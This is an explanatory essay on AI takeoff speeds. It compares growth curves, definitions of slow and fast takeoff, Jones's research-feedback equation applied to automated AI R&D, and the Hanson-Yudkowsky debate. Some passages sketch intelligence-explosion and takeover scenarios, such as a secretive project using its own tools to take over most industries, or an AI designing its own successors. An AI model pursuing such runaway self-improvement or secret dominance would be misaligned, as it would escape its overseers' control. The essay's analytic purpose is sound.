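# Exponential or gradual? The assumptions behind calculations of how fast narrow AI becomes AGI

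## What exponential, gradual and sudden mean

Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is software that does some kinds of task well, such as recognising faces or playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Researchers call the transition from one stated level of AI to a higher one a *takeoff*, and they have written equations for how long it takes since at least the 1980s. Their answers differ enormously, partly because they disagree about computers and research, and partly because they use the words "slow", "fast", "gradual" and "exponential" for different properties of the same curve.

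Calculating how fast AI becomes AGI requires a measurable definition of AGI. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave one in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. He defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes much of a plumber's work, such as looking and listening for the fault, choosing a plan, and deciding second by second what to do next. He defines AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do virtually all such tasks.

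Davidson weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020, which puts lesser systems on the same scale as AGI. An AI that can do tasks worth 20% of the total pay is a 20% AI, and AGI is a 100% AI. The AI must do the tasks *readily*, meaning that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around it within a year. *Full automation* of a share of tasks also requires enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace the workers. An AI that can do half of all tasks automates almost nothing if the hardware can run only one copy. With a percentage scale, nobody has to settle the argument over whether today's language models, which write code and prove theorems, are still narrow or already general.

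The length of a takeoff depends on its start and end points. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra recalls that in the classic usage, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, takeoff begins at AGI and ends at superintelligence. That period comes after the one from ANI to AGI. She adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a mild version of it, which makes the remaining distance to superintelligence look longer.

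Davidson had the same problem with his own forecast. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gave about a 50% chance that takeoff would last less than three years, measured from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the world economy. When he measured from 20% to 100% of AI research and development instead, he gave about a 30% chance, though his beliefs about AI were the same. He expects AI research to be automated earlier than the rest of the economy, so the measurement based on the whole economy starts later and leaves out some of the slow early part.

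### Jumps, length and acceleration

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes equally long. It can be slow or fast, so "Exponential or gradual?" is not a question about speed. A savings account at 2% interest grows exponentially and takes 35 years to double, while a quantity that doubles every four months multiplies a thousandfold in 40 months. Neither ever jumps, and the percentage growth rate stays constant in both. The amount added each year does keep getting bigger, which is what most people mean by "exponential".

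The vocabulary runs together three separate questions:

- **Continuity:** does capability ever leap far ahead of its previous trend in one step? Such a leap is a *discontinuity*.
- **Duration:** how much calendar time passes between the lower level and the upper one?
- **Acceleration:** does the percentage rate itself rise, so that doublings get shorter? Growth of this kind is *super-exponential*.

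Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. World output has accelerated slowly over five thousand years. In the historical series that Davidson uses, a doubling took about 1,300 years around 3000 BC and 19 years in the period up to 2019. A single breakthrough is a discontinuity, but it produces no lasting acceleration if progress then returns to its old percentage rate.

There are also different kinds of acceleration, and the differences between them matter more than they seem to. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares the main kinds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The table gives each a first doubling time of two years and shows the doublings that follow.

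| Growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Level after 3 years | Level after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 24 months | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 | 2.5× | 3× |
| Exponential | 24 months | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 2.8× | 4× |
| Doubly exponential | 24 months | 14 | 10 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 3.6× | 8× |
| Hyperbolic | 24 months | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 4× | infinite |

Linear growth adds the same amount every month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In doubly exponential growth, the exponent grows exponentially. How fast its doubling time shrinks depends on the starting level, and the row above assumes a start at 2 on a scale where a quantity starting at 1 would not grow. The doubling times keep getting shorter, but their sum grows without limit, so the curve is still finite at every date.

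In the hyperbolic row, the rate of increase is instead proportional to the square of the level, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times of 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on add up to 48 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord credits this example to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work behind Moore's law, the long exponential rise in computing speed. Each doubling of computing speed would also double the speed of the digital researchers, halving the wait for the next doubling. Ord calls any growth that reaches infinity at a finite date *singular*. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to reach infinity. The claim is that a hyperbola might describe a large part of the growth before some limit intervenes.

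After three years the four curves stand between 2.5 and 4 times their starting level, and anyone with noisy data would struggle to tell them apart. A year later they have nothing in common. Rising growth rates don't identify the singular case either. Ord's example is a capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. That is super-exponential, and a reader of the economics literature might take it for a hyperbola, but if the pattern continues the level grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stays finite at every date. (The same progress can also trace a different shape on another scale of measurement, so a curve means little until its author says what is on the vertical axis.)

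Economists have their own names for this distinction. Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects six decades of such terms. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call a growth explosion "Type I" if growth rates rise without bound but remain finite at any moment, and "Type II" if output becomes infinite in finite time. Other writers in the collection use "explosive" to mean only that growth is fast. Davidson used it in 2021 for world output growing by more than 30% a year, but in a 2026 paper with three co-authors he uses it for super-exponential growth. Steady growth of 35% a year would meet only the first of his definitions.

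### What people mean by slow and fast

Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. As AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) summarises his classes, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. This summary leaves weeks unclassified. Because the classes depend only on duration, a steady exponential and a single leap would belong to the same class if both covered the same distance in the same time.

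In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the words in another sense. He described a fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group, and a slow one as a continuous acceleration across the wider economy or a large firm. To make this testable, he defined a takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Recent growth has been about 3%. In a slow takeoff, people would therefore live through several years of growth far above the recent rate before output doubled in a single year.

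Christiano's test compares one doubling time with a later one so, despite its wording, it measures how sharply growth accelerates rather than how long anything takes. Davidson restates it as the ratio between successive doubling times and calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2. AI Impacts examined estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC and found only two failures of the test: the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC and, based on much sparser records, the one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the arrival of farming.

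Even singular growth, the fastest kind in any of these models, can count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test. If world output doubled in eight years, then in four, two, one, half a year and so on, the ratio between successive doubling times would always be 2, as in the hyperbolic row of the table but with a longer first step. This counts as slow because the four-year doubling comes well before the one-year doubling. Yet output would reach infinity two years after the first one-year doubling began.

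Scott Alexander made a related complaint about the term "slow takeoff" when he reviewed Davidson's report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Davidson considers the term a misnomer for his forecast of roughly three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander had used the term himself but took it back. He compared such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but which nobody would want to ski down. Three years is also too short to count as slow in Bostrom's classification.

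Alexander also argued that a "slow" takeoff must in one sense be the faster of the two. If early AI already speeds up research a little, capability at every moment is higher than in a world where AI contributes nothing until a final leap. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon is more cautious and only weakly expects the smooth path to arrive sooner on average. The caution seems right, because Alexander's argument holds only if the leap comes late. If someone finds the decisive insight next year, the sudden path reaches AGI first. Davidson gets the same ordering as Alexander when he holds fixed what it takes to train AGI, but Cotra observes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect its first milestones later. Both can be true, because Cotra is comparing people who disagree about what it takes to train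 AGI.

Raemon would replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or with the older "soft" and "hard". In this sense, a takeoff is hard if it includes leaps and soft if it doesn't, however little time it takes. These terms would describe continuity separately from speed, but people also use "soft" and "hard" loosely to mean "slow" and "fast", so the confusion can return.

### One trajectory, two verdicts

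An imagined economy shows how much the definitions differ. Its human workers produce 100 units every year. AI output starts at 0.01 units and grows tenfold each year, to 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and then 1,000 units. This growth is smooth, with a constant percentage rate, and it spreads through the whole economy, so it fits Christiano's verbal description of a slow takeoff.

Total output over these five years runs 100.01, 100.1, 101, 110, 200, 1,100. The first one-year interval in which it doubles begins just after the third year. Total output has grown by only an eighth by then, so it has not already doubled over a four-year interval, and the takeoff is fast by Christiano's numerical test. Bostrom's classification, which is based on how long a takeoff lasts, would make it moderate.

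The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises this worry about the test, and a reply to it works out roughly where the line falls. If AI output only triples every year and adds directly to human output, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when the two are equal. Over the preceding four years, AI output has grown from almost nothing to match human output, which has also grown a little. Total output has therefore more than doubled, so Christiano's test classes this takeoff as slow. Both economies contain a steady exponential with no break, and the test separates them only by steepness.

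Total output in the tenfold economy also grows by 0.1% in the first year, then by 0.9%, 9%, 82% and 450%. Someone who watched only that total would report a sharp acceleration, even though no component's growth rate changed. The total's growth rate rises because the exponential component makes up a growing share of output, and it levels off at tenfold a year once that component makes up nearly all of it.

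AI output is not the same as AI capability, so Davidson separates two kinds of takeoff. *Capability takeoff* concerns how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and surpass human intelligence. *Impact takeoff* concerns how quickly their effect on the world grows, for instance from adding about $5 trillion a year to world output to raising the economy's growth rate about tenfold. Capability might improve quickly while regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles limit its use, and if those obstacles eased over several decades, impact takeoff would be slow. Impact can also rise faster than capability did if firms adopt advanced systems with less delay than earlier ones.

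Davidson thinks impact probably matters more than capability, but that his model predicts capability better. One of his measures of impact is the time between 5% and 20% annual growth in world output. He distrusts such measures on their own because economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities exist. The economy also needs physical things. In his growth model, even an infinite supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold while the stock of equipment and the level of technology stay fixed. Growth in world output could therefore look modest during a very fast capability takeoff.

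Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology, because that shows how it would feel to people outside AI companies. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then make per calendar year. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology barely moves, then delivers centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI speeds itself up only once machines also do the physical work behind it. This is more gradual and the signs show up earlier, but progress is still super-exponential and leads from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years. So people who argue about "slow" and "fast" often agree that progress will accelerate, but disagree about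 what has to happen first. Cotra suspects that most sceptics about AI risk, by contrast, expect nothing she would call a takeoff.

### Recursive self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" has at least as many meanings. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In 2026 Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, wrote that everyone agrees the term refers to feedback in which the capabilities of AI models help improve AI models. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company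 Anthropic reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" kind of recursive self-improvement, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" kind in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* divides the term differently. In "easy" self-improvement, AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs. In "hard" self-improvement, a system rebuilds itself into a more efficient version with the same memories and goals. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 technical papers and concludes that labels such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" conflate fundamentally different ambitions.

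The choice of definition is decisive for a takeoff calculation, because most of these definitions don't specify speed. Under the loosest one, recursive self-improvement began years ago, when programmers at AI companies started writing code with AI assistance, and such feedback can fizzle out. Ord deliberately uses the term this broadly and includes feedback that fizzles out. The autonomous version doesn't imply acceleration either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects to Good's "unquestionably" because AI could do all the research without progress accelerating, if new ideas became harder to find or a scarce input such as computing power held the whole process back.

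They therefore avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and use *self-sustaining acceleration* instead. This means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. Progress that speeds up only because investors keep buying more chips doesn't meet this definition. A laboratory with no human researchers, where AI designs every successor unaided but takes a little longer each time, doesn't meet it either, although it would fully meet Favaro and Clark's definition.

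## The feedback equation that most takeoff models share

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, depends on the first AI building a second, which builds a third, and so on, though Ord notes that Good left this repetition implicit. Good also didn't consider how much harder each improvement might be than the last. Suppose each machine does research twice as fast as the one that designed it. If each new design takes one and a half times as much research as the previous one, it arrives in three quarters of the time. If it takes three times as much research, it takes 50% longer, so progress slows down even though every machine designs a better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, opens his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph and treats it as a question about growth rates, asking how much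 more cognitive ability you get by reinvesting the ability you already have.

### Jones's research equation

Most recent takeoff models borrow their answer from the economist Charles Jones, who published an equation for the growth of ideas in 1995. In the notation of the AI literature, it is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the software level, meaning the quality or efficiency of AI algorithms. For Jones it was the whole economy's stock of ideas.
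- dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time.
- L is the amount of research labour at work at that moment.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace responds to more researchers working at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
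- β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find, which economists call "fishing out".

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β), which makes the role of β easier to see. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) uses this form. If β is 1, the growth rate with the same researchers halves every time A doubles. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier ideas still help researchers add more each year as A rises, but the percentage added falls.

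Jones illustrates this with Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Chip makers kept the growth rate steady only by increasing L.

If the number of researchers is fixed and β is positive, even exponential growth is impossible. In Jones's model, economies keep growing because growing populations supply more researchers. If L grows at n% a year, A settles into growth of (λ/β) × n% a year. The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research effort*, r. If a field permanently doubles its research effort, A eventually ends up 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been.

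### Closing the loop

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of computing power, C, stays fixed. If A doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, so the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour is therefore

L = C · A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c stands for the constant δ · C^λ. Dividing by A again gives the growth rate, c · A^(λ−β), or c · A^d if d is short for λ − β.

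Each time A doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of further improvements divides it by 2^β. Good left out the comparison between these two effects. If λ is larger than β, or equivalently, since β is positive, if r is above 1, growth accelerates. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is larger, growth slows down.

The research group Epoch AI derives the same condition in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and calls the outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", terms it takes from Cotra. Epoch AI considers fixed computing power a conservative assumption, since AI companies are buying more chips. But in the equation, software progress also depends only on thinking. If researchers need computing power for experiments too, and better software doesn't reduce that need, the equation overstates the case for acceleration.

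The constant c has no effect on the threshold. Doubling the number of chips would make progress 2^λ times as fast at every level of A, but it wouldn't change d. A company can therefore speed up its progress greatly by spending more and still see progress slow down once its spending stops growing.

### Three cases

The table shows what happens for three values of d if the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months. Durations are in months.

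| d | Example values | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 9th | All nine doublings | Growth rate after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | λ = 0.7, β = 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 23.8 | 107 | 0.15× |
| 0 | λ = 1, β = 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 1× |
| 0.39 | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 17 | 11× |

In the first case each doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. A still grows without limit, although people call this case a fizzle. After ten years software is about 700 times as good as at the start, compared with about 100 million times under steady exponential growth.

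The third case comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They average central estimates of λ and β from three areas of AI research, which gives 1.40 and 1.01 and so a d of 0.39. (The underlying estimates are uncertain enough to allow values of r below 1.) Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. To make growth ten times faster, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. They round this up to nine doublings and add up the durations:

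4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 17 months are counted from full automation, not from today. The 4.5 months for the first doubling is an estimate of how long software improvements alone currently take to double the efficiency of AI training. The calculation therefore assumes that progress will be as fast when full automation begins as it is now.

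Most of the acceleration comes near the end. After 17 months, growth is ten times faster and A has risen about 370-fold, which would have taken 38 months at the original pace. Software is then only 21 months ahead of the old trend, but in the equation A reaches infinity less than two months later, at 19 months. In this kind of growth, the time remaining before infinity is inversely proportional to the current growth rate, so when the rate has risen tenfold, 90% of the time has passed.

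The value of 1.40 for λ is somewhat suspect. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of stepping on toes. Jones allows any positive λ, but Ord's version of the equation keeps it at or below 1. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, d would be −0.01 and there would be no explosion. But changing λ alone is a bit unfair, because steady past growth is better evidence for the ratio λ/β, or r, than for either number. Progress accelerates or not depending on r, at a speed that depends on d. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β is 0.72 and d is 0.28, and growth becomes ten times faster after about 23 months instead of 17.

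### The same threshold in other notations

These papers define r differently. Chan and colleagues and Epoch AI use it for λ/β, while Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both versions are above 1 in exactly the same circumstances, and they are nearly equal when β is close to 1. With Chan and colleagues' values, both come to 1.39, so the two definitions are easy to confuse.

With other values, the ratio and the exponent differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 but the exponent is 1.3. Each doubling then takes 81% as long as the last, and after a first doubling of 4.5 months, A reaches infinity at 24 months. Someone who used the ratio as the exponent in Ord's equation would wrongly conclude that each doubling takes half as long as the last and that A reaches infinity at nine months.

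Cunningham and colleagues derive the threshold from the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%. This is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity divided by the percentage change in another that causes it. They calculate it by adding up the separate effects of A on its own progress. In the simple model, the direct effect contributes 1 − β, because existing software makes new discoveries easier or harder, and the effect through the AI researchers contributes λ. The total is 1 + λ − β, the same as Ord's exponent, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. They don't assume λ and β are constant, so growth in their model can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

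Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, writes the threshold as a *recursive reproduction number*, similar to the reproduction number for epidemics, where an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. The number is a fraction. Its numerator is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives the development process. Its denominator is how quickly research productivity falls as the easy discoveries run out. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

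Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how much the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks equally well has fallen. On that scale, Jones's λ is the gain and β is the rate at which research gets harder. If the whole gain feeds back into research without loss or delay, the reproduction number is λ/β, which Chan and colleagues call r.

The surviving share is a useful addition because AI systems might propose excellent improvements that wait for human review, fail their tests or never make it into the next model. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, if only 60% of the gain survived, the reproduction number would be 0.83 and progress would slow. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold, since it isn't a fixed level of intelligence.

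Burtsev's version also covers laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and improvements at one add 0.4 at the other. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

### What has to be true for the equation to hold

The equation is a power law, with the same λ and β at every level of A. This matters because under a power law, any growth even slightly faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord gives a plausible alternative. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another's work. Then dA/dt is proportional to A · log(A), so A grows doubly exponentially and never reaches infinity in finite time.

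A power law can also fail far outside the range where economists have tested it. Chan and colleagues note that past tests involved growth of a few percent a year. They also estimate that one leading AI company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ today. Taken literally, a power law with λ at 1.40 implies that going from 2,000 researchers to 2 million would make progress about 16,000 times faster and double software every 12 minutes, which is not credible. The 17-month calculation avoids this problem only because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the sudden jump in the workforce.

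The equation also uses a single quantity, A, for all AI progress. The step L = C · A is clearly right if A measures how efficiently a given AI system runs, since doubling that efficiency doubles the number of copies. But Ord points out that this is a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because it produces more researchers, not smarter ones. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

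If A instead measures how efficiently companies can train AI, progress produces better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that doubling A is worth twice as many researchers, which they call "potentially questionable". This assumption could understate the gain, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. They also admit that existing estimates of r use training efficiency, although running costs determine the size of the workforce, and nobody knows whether r is similar for both.

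Another assumption is that every improvement takes effect immediately. Ord compares the real process to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Those steps are short enough for a smooth curve to describe them well, but in AI they could last months. In the third case above, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, while training a leading model can currently take three months or more. Ord shows that if the time around the loop can't fall below some minimum, growth can still accelerate but can never reach infinity.

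Finally, the equation sets no upper limit on capability. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because physical limits restrict what software can get out of a given set of chips, but they don't know how far away those limits are. In one version of Burtsev's model, improvements get harder to find as capability approaches the limit of the current research approach. The reproduction number then falls towards zero, so an explosion ends by itself unless a new approach raises the limit.

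The 17-month result depends heavily on the height of the ceiling, because it requires A to rise 370-fold on the same hardware. If software could improve only 100-fold, it would reach that limit after roughly 16 months. Progress would by then be about six times as fast as at the start, and it would never become ten times as fast.

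## The view that general AI arrives in a sudden jump

Jones's equation assumes that the same λ and β hold at every level of software. People who expect general AI to arrive suddenly think this assumption fails at some level, either because AI gains a missing ability or because it becomes good enough to improve itself without help. Yudkowsky has made a detailed case for this view, and in late 2008 he debated it with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

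Yudkowsky illustrates a threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, much like Burtsev's reproduction number. While k was below 1, the neutron count rose a little each time the team pulled out the control rod, then levelled off. When they pulled it out another twelve inches, k reached 1.0006 and the count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. Each doubling took that long only because some neutrons came out with a delay. With the same k and no delay, it would have taken a tenth of a second.

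The uranium example shows that a small, steady change in a cause can switch a system from levelling off to growing explosively, though Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that AI resembles uranium.

### From apes to people

The main evidence for a similar jump in intelligence comes from human evolution. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar overall anatomy. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, yet humans have become capable of travelling to the Moon. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to better "algorithms" in the brain, because evolution could have enlarged an existing organ much faster.

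He also uses this history to argue that intelligence doesn't get much harder to improve as it rises. On his rough dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. He admits these markers are arbitrary, so he adds other evidence. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought our ancestors little benefit, a more efficient brain would have shrunk to save energy, but their brains grew. Chimpanzees should also have had time to catch up if each step had been much harder than the last.

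Yudkowsky uses a result from genetics to answer the objection that selection pressure on brains may have increased over time, hiding the rising difficulty of improving them. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N, and needs about 2·ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, while one with a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and takes about 26,000. So if each improvement had brought much less benefit than the one before, evolution would have slowed almost to a stop.

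If engineers needed 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, Yudkowsky would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach human level. This is a decent argument that the last stretch is short compared with everything before it. It is weaker evidence for a jump, because evolution took nearly two million years to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans.

Language might be a better example of a threshold, since it let knowledge accumulate across generations. But if it was a one-time gain, AI can't repeat it. Yudkowsky replies that people may be only 1% of the way past this threshold, because they can't copy whole skills from one mind to another as AIs might. The first 1% could still have brought most of the benefit, but he points out that the printing press seemed to bring larger returns than speech or writing, although it came later. The ape comparison alone doesn't show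 how much is left to gain.

### Reinvestment and Bostrom's formula

Yudkowsky's other main argument is about reinvestment. If you spend the interest on a bond, you receive the same amount every year, but if you buy more bonds with it, your wealth grows exponentially. Evolution improved brains without getting any better at evolving, and scientists have since improved their knowledge with roughly the same brains. An AI that improves its own algorithms could quickly reinvest its gains. A gain of 0.1% an hour compounds to about a 6,300-fold increase in a year.

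Yudkowsky expects AI self-improvement either to stall or to explode. A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, might run 50% faster after recompiling itself, but it can do this only once. Eurisko, an early AI program that rewrote its own rules of thumb, managed a few rounds of improvement and then stopped. For AI to improve at a steady, human pace, the difficulty of further improvement would have to rise at just the right rate, a possibility Yudkowsky calls the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

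The keyhole may be wider than it sounds. In Jones's equation, the keyhole is the range of d near zero. If d is 0.1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, growth takes five years to become ten times faster. Software would have to improve ten-billion-fold to reach that speed, and it would probably hit some limit first.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a simple formula for the same feedback, which Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, explains and extends. The rate of improvement equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance:

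dI/dt = O / R(I)

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that people or the system itself put into improving it, and R is how much effort the next unit of intelligence takes. If a fixed team does all the work and R is constant, I rises by the same amount each year. Once the system does nearly all the work itself, its effort is proportional to its intelligence, so O can be replaced by I. The result then depends on R:

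- **Constant recalcitrance**, R = k, gives dI/dt = I/k, which is exponential growth.
- **Falling recalcitrance**, R = k/I, gives dI/dt = I²/k, which is hyperbolic growth.
- **Rising recalcitrance**, R = k·I, gives dI/dt = 1/k, so the system adds the same amount each year and never accelerates.

Falling recalcitrance is less unusual than it may seem. If a fixed team doubles a system's ability at regular intervals, recalcitrance must already be falling in this way. When the system takes over the team's work, the model's steady exponential growth becomes growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Bostrom's example was Moore's law, but Hoffman doubts that it fits because the effort behind it was never fixed.

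Suppose a team supplies 10 units of effort, the system starts at 1, and R = 100/I. The system's intelligence then grows at (10 + I)% a year:

| System's intelligence | Growth rate | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0 |
| 10, equal to the team | 20% | 17.0 |
| 90 | 100% | 22.9 |
| 990 | 1,000% | 23.9 |
| infinite | infinite | 24.0 |

This system's curve is continuous, and the system passes through every level, though anyone who checked on it once a decade would call the result a jump. In Bostrom's formula, intelligence can skip a level only if recalcitrance falls to zero. A breakthrough that cut recalcitrance a thousandfold overnight would make the curve a thousand times steeper from that point, but would leave no gap in it.

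So the formula alone can't establish a jump. That requires a further claim, such as that a single insight supplies many abilities at once, or that an AI slightly below some threshold is nearly useless. Yudkowsky's own scenario doesn't require a literal gap either, since he says the period of self-improvement before superintelligence might last "months or years, or days or seconds".

### What Hanson and Christiano reply

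Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps them secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thinks a few extra insights wouldn't have saved the plan, because good tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

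Yudkowsky replies that the work of Engelbart's team did too little to improve the team's own abilities. He also thinks that AI projects may not share their advances. China can grow faster than Australia because it imports knowledge that others have produced, but chimpanzees couldn't import human genes. If AI designs are too different to exchange improvements, or companies keep them secret, the leading project could pull away from the others as humans did from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky concedes that openly shared code sped up progress in computer chess, and this made him take Hanson's view more seriously.

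Hoffman adds that even a secretive AI might depend on the wider economy. In his simplest model, intelligence depends equally on software, which the AI writes itself, and hardware, which it has to buy. The AI improves fastest if it spends half its effort earning money for hardware.

Hanson's forecast is still fast, with a world economy that doubles in a month to a year and gains spread over many participants. He also expected AI to start as software copies of human brains. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander observes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, which makes Hanson's version less relevant. He adds that Christiano has since become the main defender of gradual progress.

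In 2018, Christiano made an argument that doesn't depend on brain copies. Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, he argued, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, which should already be extremely useful. Many companies will be competing to make AI useful, so they won't leave large, easy improvements unmade. He therefore expects growth to rise through intermediate rates, as in his test based on the doubling of world output.

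Christiano also answers the ape comparison with what *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls the "changing selection pressures argument". Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so their near-total lack of both doesn't show that such abilities are hard to reach gradually. A process that optimises for one thing can produce sudden changes in another. AI developers, by contrast, work directly on usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

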